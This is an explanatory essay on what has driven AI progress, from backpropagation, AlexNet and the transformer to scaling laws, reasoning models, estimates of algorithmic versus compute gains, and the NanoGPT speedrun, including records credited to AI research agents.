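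AlexNet also used some fairly new techniques. Its units passed positive signals through unchanged and blocked negative ones. A small test network with units of this kind reached a given training error six times faster than one whose units used the usual S-shaped curve. AlexNet also used dropout, which Hinton's group had just introduced and which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. These techniques mattered, but they mainly helped a design from the 1980s use much more data and computing power.

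Other researchers were close to the Toronto group's result. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland trained convolutional networks on GPUs and won a contest in recognising traffic signs. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the first jump on ImageNet to their work that year, but they had tested on smaller collections of images. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* notes that earlier results on small datasets had failed to change the field. Without the Toronto group, somebody else with GPUs would probably have had a similar success within a few years.

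The original decision was to attempt ImageNet, and according to the Computer History Museum, Ilya Sutskever talked Alex Krizhevsky into it. Krizhevsky had already written GPU code for convolutional networks and tried it on a much smaller dataset. He extended the code to use two GPUs, ran it in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent the next year adjusting and retraining the network. In the University of Toronto's *The neural network that led to a Nobel Prize*, Hinton says that "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work" and that he himself got the prize.

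### Attention and the transformer

By 2014 neural networks could translate short sentences but did badly with long ones. One network processed the source sentence word by word and compressed it into a single list of numbers, from which a second network produced the translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced a method they called attention, which gave the second network access to every source word at each step, with learned weights for how much each word should count. On an English–French test, attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

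Their system was still recurrent, which means that it processed words one after another. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, removed that restriction in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017). For each word, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. If the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these lists and $d$ is the length of a key, then

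$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the query for "it" can match the key for "trophy", so information about the trophy reaches the representation of "it". The calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast, and during training it processes all the words at once. A recurrent network needs 50 sequential steps for a 50-word sentence, no matter how many chips it runs on.

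On English–German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4, two points above the best earlier system, after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. The smaller one trained for 12 hours and scored 27.3, which also beat every earlier system. The team estimated that the smaller run used about $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. AlexNet's two GPUs could have done that many in 12 days at their peak speed of 1.6 trillion operations a second each, or in perhaps a month or two in practice. Collections of several million translated sentences also existed in 2012. The ingredients added after 2012 were ideas: attention, the residual shortcut, better methods of adjusting weights and normalising signals, and finally the proposal to drop recurrence.

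Several groups had parts of the solution. In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A month before the transformer paper, a group at Facebook published a translation model that replaced recurrence with convolutions. Schmidhuber points to his own networks of the early 1990s, which are mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of attention. The Google team's new idea was to rely on attention alone, and people around them doubted it. According to a 2024 article in Wired, the sceptics included team member Jakob Uszkoreit's father, a computational linguist.

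### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws

OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 to predict the next token of ordinary text. By 2018, several groups had found that a network trained in roughly this way was a good starting point for other language tasks. GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. It set records on seven of eight standard language modelling tests without being trained on those tests.

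In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements that turned growth into a plan. They trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve as the number of parameters $N$ rises, as long as the data don't run short:

$$L(N) \propto N^{-0.076}.$$

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold reduced the loss by about 16%. Within wide limits, it hardly mattered whether the network was deep or wide. A laboratory could therefore train a series of small models and forecast how well a much larger one would predict text before paying to train it. It could not use this method to forecast what the larger model's lower loss would make it useful for.

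GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it got 86.4% right when given a few examples. The previous record was 68%. The training run took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about 600,000 times as many as AlexNet's, so AlexNet's two graphics cards would have taken more than 9,000 years to do it. Hooker cites an estimate that the run cost over $12 million.

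Other companies had the knowledge and the means. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found similar curves in 2017 for translation, speech and images. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft trained language models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters between 2019 and early 2020. Google had invented the transformer and probably owned more computing power than OpenAI could rent, so it could have trained something like GPT-3 first.

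Many researchers thought this would be a waste of money. In 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues pointed out that a recent doubling in model size had gained only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, and argued that growth by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. Hooker expressed similar doubts a few months after GPT-3 appeared, citing two image networks in which nearly twice as many parameters had raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%. *backstory of backpropagation* recounts that in the 1980s people told Terrence Sejnowski that a network with 18,629 weights had far too many to learn anything general, but the network learned to read English text aloud.

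OpenAI's first recipe for scaling was also partly wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, scored 67.5% on a broad exam of academic and professional subjects. DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute, had scored 60%.

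### Reasoning models

A reasoning model produces a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but published little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a method in detail when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, a program compares the final answers with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its weight in training is

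$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

When only one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds, that success gets a weight of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half the attempts succeed. The model therefore learns most from rare successes on hard problems.

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, OpenAI reported 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o and 74% for o1, with one attempt per problem. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero, which learned without human examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 71% during training.

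The components were older. In 1992 Ronald Williams, the third author of the 1986 backpropagation paper, published the learning rule that Morris cites in Freethink. Researchers at Google found in 2021 and 2022 that language models do better when they write out their steps. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own successful chains of reasoning, which was already close to the central idea.

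The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has only a 1.6% chance of including a success, and the model learns nothing from a group without one because all the rewards are equal. At a success rate of 15.6%, about 93% of groups include at least one success. DeepSeek also tried the same training on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, which reached only 47% on the contest. When the researchers trained that small model on solutions written by R1, it reached 72.6%, so it was large enough to learn the skill but could not discover it by trial and error.

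DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needed a capable base model, and training that base model took most of the computing. By DeepSeek's figures, the extra training that produced R1 took about 5% as many chip-hours. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models, if allowed enough attempts, could solve as many problems as the reasoning models made from them. This suggests that the extra training mostly made existing abilities more reliable, at least in the models they tested.

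Rivals caught up quickly. DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model about ten weeks after o1 came out, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similar method with similar results in the same week as R1. Both had a hint of what to try, because OpenAI's announcement had named reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. DeepSeek itself chose to rely on a crude reward. Its researchers had also tried grading each intermediate step and searching through possible steps as Go programs search through moves, but neither worked. Later models took the same method further. DeepSeek's May 2025 update scored 87.5% on the next year's contest, up from 70%, while the average length of its reasoning nearly doubled to 23,000 tokens.

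### The hardware lottery

Neural networks succeeded on GPUs, which were designed for video games. Hooker calls this the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of the day, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors fetch data through a single narrow channel, which slows the large matrix multiplications in a neural network. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but they had too few customers to pay for improvements, while GPUs had plenty because people wanted to play games. According to Hooker, a few GPUs in 2013 did a job that had taken Google 16,000 processor cores a year earlier.

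The longest delay Hooker describes is that of Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but had trouble making parts precise enough to build it. Engineers didn't have suitable electronic parts until around the Second World War, and by then they had to rediscover many of his concepts because nothing connected their work to his. An idea that waits too long may contribute nothing, which is nearly what happened to Linnainmaa's thesis.

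If Hooker is right, a failed idea may still be a good one. Suppose half of all new ideas are good, and a good idea succeeds only if it suits the available hardware. If 20% of ideas suit it, then 44% of the failures were good ideas, so failure is very weak evidence that an idea is bad. If 90% suit it, only 9% of the failures were good. Nobody knows the real percentage, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

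Software can have the same effect. Hooker argues that the popular AI languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, favoured programs that manipulate logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. The obstacle can't have been very large, because Hinton wrote his backpropagation program in LISP in a weekend.

The word "lottery" also makes success sound more accidental than it often is. The transformer suits GPUs because its inventors wanted a network that could train in parallel. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends going further by developing algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. Testing ideas this way is slow and expensive, since a new chip typically takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could lead the field to neglect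 alternatives such as text diffusion, which starts with a rough version of a whole passage and refines it.

### Capsule networks and Boltzmann machines

Hooker's main recent example is the capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017 with the aim of recognising objects from new angles. A capsule is a group of units that represents one object or part of an object. The length of its output vector gives the probability that the object or part is present, and the direction gives properties such as its position and angle. Capsules for parts send their outputs to capsules for whole objects, and the connection gets stronger when several parts agree, so two eyes and a mouth in the right places activate the capsule for a face. The first version matched the best results on handwritten digits with fewer parameters than an ordinary convolutional network, and dozens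 of follow-up papers appeared.

Barham and Isard (2019) found in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* that capsules ran acceptably on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and other accelerators. Engineers had tuned the software for those chips to a small set of standard operations, and capsules needed different ones. The best workaround copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than the calculation required. On this evidence, capsules may have been a good idea that happened not to suit the available chips and software.

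Later evidence points to the idea itself, or at least to the way researchers implemented it. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 capsule networks on small images, where slow code is not a serious obstacle. According to the theory, different images should produce different connections between parts and wholes. In the middle layers, however, a capsule sent its output to nearly the same place whatever the image showed. Many capsules also received so little training signal that they stopped working. In one design with 16 capsules per layer, only about six were still active in the fourth layer. The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues found in the literature reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, while other methods reached about 90%.

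Faster capsule code would probably have helped researchers find these faults sooner, but it would not have removed them. The broader idea of representing parts and wholes may still be sound. Hinton proposed another way to do this in 2021, but nobody had built it by the time Mitterreiter and colleagues wrote their paper.

The Boltzmann machine, the invention that Hinton preferred to backpropagation, failed for a different reason. Its units switch on and off at random, and its learning rule strengthens a connection if two units are on together more often when the network receives data than when it runs freely:

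$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \langle s_i s_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle s_i s_j \rangle_{\text{free}}.$$

Hinton called the Boltzmann machine's learning rule the nicest piece of theory he would ever do. The rule uses the difference between two averages, but both come from random samples, and their difference is often smaller than the sampling error. If each average is uncertain by 0.01, the difference is uncertain by about 0.014, which is nearly three times a true difference of 0.005. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many samples. Sejnowski, who had invented the machine with Hinton, found backpropagation about ten times faster and, with longer training, more accurate. Computers have become millions of times faster since then, but the Boltzmann machine hasn't caught up because backpropagation benefited as well. Its descendants did help to revive interest in deep networks around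 2006. Both of Hinton's inventions were original and elegant, so those qualities didn't predict which one the field would come to depend on.

### Comparing the five advances

| Advance | Idea | Success | Enabling input | Independent discoverers | Original decision | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | Smooth units | Linnainmaa, Werbos, Rumelhart, Parker, LeCun | Show that hidden units learn useful features | Ambiguous |
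| AlexNet | 1989 | 2012 | GPUs, ImageNet | Cireșan's group, on smaller images | Attempt ImageNet with a large network | Scarce compute and data |
| Transformer | 2014 (attention), 2017 (attention alone) | 2017 | Attention, residual shortcuts | Partial versions at Google and Facebook | Drop recurrence | Scarce ideas |
| GPT-3 | 2017–2020 (scaling curves) | 2020 | Money, chips, web text | Baidu, for the curves | Pay for a model 100 times larger | Ambiguous |
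| Reasoning models | 1992 (learning rule), 2022 (training on own reasoning) | 2024 | Capable base models | DeepSeek and Moonshot, after o1 | Reward only the final answer (DeepSeek) | Mostly scarce compute and data |

Backpropagation is an ambiguous case because researchers lacked the judgement to see that the idea was worth testing. At least five people had the idea, so it can't have been very rare, and a test would have taken three minutes on a 1960s supercomputer, so computing power can't have been the obstacle. The transformer is the best evidence that ideas are scarce, but it may have given Google only a short lead. Facebook's convolutional translator scored 25.2 with a single model, about two points behind the smaller transformer, and people would have gone on improving it. The conclusion about reasoning models could also change, because OpenAI may have had everything it needed for two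 years before o1. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, after Zelikman and colleagues had published.

GPT-3 is the hardest case to classify. Building it was an engineering programme, with a known architecture, a known objective and an automatic measure of success. The scaling curves were original research, because they explained something nobody had measured properly before. The decision to spend millions of dollars based on those curves was a matter of research taste, and well-informed people disagreed about it. Building GPT-3 took OpenAI's opinions as well as a budget larger than a university's, and a laboratory with the same money but Bisk's opinions would not have built it.

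The period after OpenAI published its results helps to separate the two inputs, because nobody then needed unusual judgement to see that a large model was worth building. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, announced a model of about the same size as OpenAI's in August 2021, and DeepMind and Google had larger ones by the following April. Most university groups were just as convinced by then but still could not afford to build one.

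## How much measured progress comes from new ideas?

The dates of the five advances show which input arrived last, but not how much each contributed. To measure that, researchers divide progress into growth in compute and algorithmic progress, meaning any improvement that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. If original ideas determine how fast AI advances, much of its progress should be algorithmic. But algorithmic progress also includes cleaner data and hundreds of small adjustments. Estimates of how much it reduces the compute needed each year range from a factor of about 1.6 to a factor of 60.

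### Separating algorithms from compute

If an old method needs 400 hours on a cluster to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 100, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. A laboratory that adopts it and also buys ten times as many chips has 40 times as much "effective compute", because it would have needed 40 times as many chips to do as well with the old method.

Few people have trained old and new models side by side, so most estimates rely on published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. They started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published with Chinchilla, in which the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

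$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

They then assumed that every parameter and every token counted for a little more each year, and found the yearly increase that best fitted the data. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this gives a gain of about 22,000 times. The physical compute that developers used grew about a million times over the same years. Effective compute, which combines the two gains, therefore grew about 22 billion times, and physical compute accounted for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

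They also estimated how much each input had improved the predictions, using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. As an invented example, suppose more compute alone would raise a score by 4 points, better algorithms alone by 1, and both together by 9. Compute adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so it gets credit for 6, and algorithms get the other 3. Four of the nine points appear only when both inputs improve, and the method splits those equally. On the real data, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

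Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure. No pair of models in their data showed a gain that large, and their method couldn't distinguish better data from better ways of using it. They also assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a tiny model as in a huge one, which turned out to matter a lot.

### Why the estimates range so widely

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two well-known figures that agree with the 2024 estimate: a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 based on falling prices. Other recent estimates are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and got 6 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be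 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16 to 60. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Ho's personal guess is 10.

Two teams ran experiments instead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared old and new designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also varied the training text.

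| Source | Evidence | Times less compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 that reached each level with least compute | 16–60 | 2–200 (forecast for the next year) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement after reviewing the estimates | 10 | 2–50 |
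| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | – |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

Part of the spread is noise. MIRI picks a level of capability, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and draws a line through them. If there are only a few such models, the slope can be absurdly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, did about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, in a year.

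The statistical models have a different weakness. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that capability $C$ rises with the logarithm of training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, developers need $e^{\Delta b/k}$ times less compute for the same capability. With the average values, $\Delta b = 0.297$ and $k = 0.168$, they need about 6 times less each year. But the estimate of $k$ comes from just three families of Llama models with four models each. Two families give reductions of 4 and 5 times a year, and the third gives 20. Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress, found a different problem in the 2024 model, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any time. Ho concedes in the Epoch AI review that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times lower.

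The estimates also measure different things. MIRI measures how fast other developers can catch up with a level already reached, and they can train on the leading model's outputs to do so. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, though DistilBERT couldn't have been trained this way without it.

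A developer trying to pass the frontier has no better model to copy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development? (2026)* finds that compute explains most of the performance of the top models, and that compute's share rose from 77% to 88%. Better methods became much more important for the smallest models that reach a given level of performance. Researchers disagree about the frontier, however. By Ho, Denain and colleagues' central estimates, better algorithms alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, over half of the actual 0.55.

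### Better data

Patel and Han took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, $10^{19}$ operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the oldest design to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, in that a design that raised scores with one collection of text usually raised them with the others. Even so, the two factors can't just be multiplied together. Patel and Han's figure for the combined gain, 1.57 a year, compounds to about 15 over six years, whereas 12.0 times 3.7 is 44.

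The early collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For later collections, developers searched far more of the web and trained programs to predict which pages would make a model better. This required an idea, but most of the work is engineering. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that automated researchers could find many such improvements just by trying them.

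Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. He saw new architectures from DeepSeek and Google, and a new training method called Muon, as signs that this was changing. But he attributed even the success of reasoning models partly to data, because it depended on capable base models.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design didn't matter. Their small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from careful selection of text, while a large model can absorb more low-quality text. Much design research has also aimed to prevent failures in very large training runs, such as weight updates that explode or chips that run out of memory. A fix that makes such a run possible can be very useful, but may have a compute-equivalent gain of 1 in a small experiment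 that would have worked without it.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by removing or replacing one component of a modern model at a time, such as the activation function or the method of adjusting weights. They then measured how much more compute each altered model needed. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes they tested, including the move from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to transformers, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so combining the gains reported in separate papers exaggerates progress.

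They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. At an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The gap widened because the transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. If the reducible part of the loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and $C^{-\beta}$ for the new one, the new method can match an old run that used compute $C$ with an amount proportional to $C^{\alpha/\beta}$. The gain is then

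$$G(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1.5 times $\alpha$, the exponent is a third, and a thousand times more compute makes the gain ten times larger, even if nobody invents anything new. Training budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1 times a year, so the gain would appear to grow by 60% a year.

Most later refinements of the transformer had no such effect. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four of them to recreate an early transformer, its loss fell at nearly the same rate as the modern one's. They found one other important change that grows with scale, the switch from OpenAI's original recipe for dividing compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's. At 2023 levels of compute, they estimate:

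| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer's gain was only about sevenfold, or a fifth of algorithmic progress, but their method left little room for the gain to vary with scale.

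The same published ideas produced much larger gains for people with larger computing budgets. At $10^{16}$ operations, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20 times. By these figures, only about 37% of the full 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, was available without a large computer. The standard method counts the full gain as algorithmic progress, even though most of it appeared only as budgets grew. But a laboratory with the same budget and only LSTMs would have got none of it. The new ideas and the larger budgets made each other more useful, as did the residual shortcut and the extra layers.

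The choice of baseline can even determine whether there is any measured progress. One example is a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because it is always twice theirs.

The gains came mostly from two changes, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a few insights matter most better than it fits Hanson's view that progress comes from many small ones. Those insights are hard to recognise, because a method that looks mediocre on a small computer may be the best one on a large computer. A university group could therefore have the right idea and abandon it. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances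 needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters for this comparison, then extended the trend by about five orders of magnitude in compute, so a small error in the slope could change the result greatly. Epoch AI's review of an earlier version of the paper gives a total of more than 20,000 at a compute level about eight times higher. Researchers have also spent much longer learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. But their analysis stopped at 2023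 and didn't test data or reasoning training. Ho points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A statistical estimate of algorithmic progress can't show which improvements were original. Somebody has to examine them one by one, and the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, makes this possible. Contestants compete to write the fastest program for training a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a set of web text falls to 3.28. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, making training about 31 times faster.

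In April 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published a study that classifies every record by where its main idea came from. An imported idea applies a technique or software library from elsewhere without much change, an adapted idea significantly modifies existing work, and an invented idea originated in the speedrun. METR also rates how non-obvious each idea was, on a scale of shallow, moderate, deep and breakthrough.

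Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. Counting the minutes saved would be misleading. A change that makes training 1.6 times faster saves 17 minutes if it comes first, when a run takes 45 minutes, but less than one minute if it comes last. Logarithms avoid this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the order makes no difference:

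$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\ln s_i}{\ln 6.7 + \ln 3.0 + \ln 1.6}.$$

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7 times | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0 times | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6 times | 14% |

The same correction applies to how deep the changes were. METR reports that shallow and moderate changes accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold improvement. On a logarithmic scale that is 88% of the improvement, rather than the two-thirds given by simple division, because deep ideas and breakthroughs supplied only the remaining factor of 1.5.

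### A new optimizer, a new library and a changed constant

Muon, the optimizer behind the third record, is METR's example of a breakthrough. An optimizer is the procedure for adjusting a model's weights after each batch of text. The usual adjustment to a matrix of weights can be large in a few directions and tiny in the rest. Muon makes the sizes more even, using an older numerical method that runs quickly on GPUs. According to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), Muon cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Developers later used it for much larger models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.

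Record 12 came from moving the program to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for writing efficient attention code. METR credits the change with a 30% speedup, more than Muon achieved. FlexAttention's developers needed considerable skill to build it, but the contestant mostly had to rewrite the program to use it. For record 18, somebody lowered the limit on the model's scores for possible next tokens from 30 to 15, and anyone could have tried other values.

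Switching to FlexAttention saved more minutes in the speedrun than Muon did, but speedrun times don't measure whether a change gives other developers something they didn't have. Muon did this, whereas FlexAttention was already available to everyone.

### Where the ideas came from

METR's split shows where the speedrun got its ideas, so the 14% does not mean that invention contributes little to AI progress. Somebody invented every imported idea, usually at a university or a company, and often years earlier. The first contestants started from an old design and could catch up by copying published research.

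For most of the contest, a lack of new ideas did not limit the contestants, because they could still go faster by applying other people's work. Most companies and universities that train models are in a similar position. A frontier laboratory has less to copy, so the later records, set after contestants had used the ideas that were easiest to borrow, may be a better guide to its situation.

Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention. About 19 of the 57 later records (33%) were inventions, including a new form of attention and a way of giving the model information about pairs of neighbouring tokens that takes little compute. But the first 20 records made training 15 times faster, and the other 57 only about twice as fast again. Muon accounts for about half of the 1.6-times speedup from inventions, which leaves a factor of about 1.27 for the 19 later inventions together, or a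 little over 1% each.

On a logarithmic scale, that factor is about a third of the later progress, so the later inventions contributed about as much per record as the imports and adaptations around them. This estimate is rough because METR rounded the 1.6. It suggests that original ideas became more important as easy imports became scarcer, though not that each one was especially powerful.

### Failures, small models and a single reader

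The record contains only ideas that worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one import in three succeeds and one invention in thirty. The 20 inventions would then have taken 600 attempts and the 57 other records 171, so contestants would have spent most of their effort on inventions, the category with the smallest share of the gains. Researchers would need to count failures too in order to know whether another hour of original thinking would speed things up more than another hour of engineering.

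Success on a small model may not carry over to a large one. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable ideas bring larger gains as compute grows, the speedrun would undervalue them. It would also reward tricks that stop working in models a thousand times larger.

Training can also get faster without using less compute, if the chips do the same operations faster. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that this accounted for only a minor part of the time saved, and that most came from doing fewer operations. The gap between speed and compute was larger over a longer period. METR cites an estimate by Whitfill that training a model equal to the original GPT-2 of 2019 became 707 times faster on the same hardware, while the number of operations fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which would be a factor of 27 to 41 over seven years. Cunningham and colleagues'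 factor of 700 for GPT-2 is close to Whitfill's, so part of it may also come from faster use of the chips.

The exact percentages aren't reliable, because the categories are a matter of judgement. One person at METR classified all the records, with help from Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, and no second person classified them to see how often the two would agree. Counting Muon as an adaptation, because the numerical method inside it is old, would lower the share of invented ideas from 14% to about 7%. Counting half of the adapted gain as invention would raise it to about 29%. In either case, imports and adaptations would still account for most of the progress.

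The gains in the same contest can also be divided by type of work. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the changes from one stretch of 2025, with a rough estimate of the seconds each saved. Changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and changes to the code that runs them saved about 9. By these estimates, machine-learning research contributed about twice as much as engineering. Most of the changes to the model were small or borrowed, however, so this result is consistent with METR's figures, which could be cited to show that originality hardly matters.

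### Records credited to AI agents

By April 2026 the official history credited four records jointly to an AI agent and a human contributor. Teams had built all four agents specially for this kind of research. *Aster* (2026), a paper about one of them, gives the speedups for three: 1.3% for Hiverge, 0.9% for Locus and 1.6% for Aster, a total of less than 4%. Aster's improvement, from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, came from using the chip's memory more efficiently. The fourth agent, Station, changed the training schedule and also found that one of the settings had no effect in the compiled program, a bug that people had missed for months.

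METR rates none of these four cases as deep. But most recent human records weren't deep either, and four cases are too few to show a difference. Nobody has published how much compute the agents used, how many attempts failed, or how much the human partners guided them.

In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect reported on agents working autonomously on a separate speedrun for optimizers. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving.

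## What is scarce inside AI laboratories today?

Researchers at a frontier laboratory may be held back by different shortages than contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, who all use the same eight chips and can read every earlier record. The researchers compete with colleagues for chips and can't see what rival companies have tried. To find out what limits them, outsiders can ask them, look at what their employers spend money on and, since 2025, look at what happened to AI progress when machines took over most of the programming.

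### What researchers say

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mainly about whether AI could automate AI research and what might prevent it. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Many of them said that AI lacked creativity. Two thought instead that AI systems could easily produce ideas in bulk, and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad. One PhD student added that most ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few.

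These answers are much more relevant to the automation claim than to the missing-ideas claim, because the participants were describing what AI systems would find hard, not what their own teams lacked. One laboratory researcher did describe the present, calling human time "a very key constraint on progress", but that time includes debugging as well as thinking.

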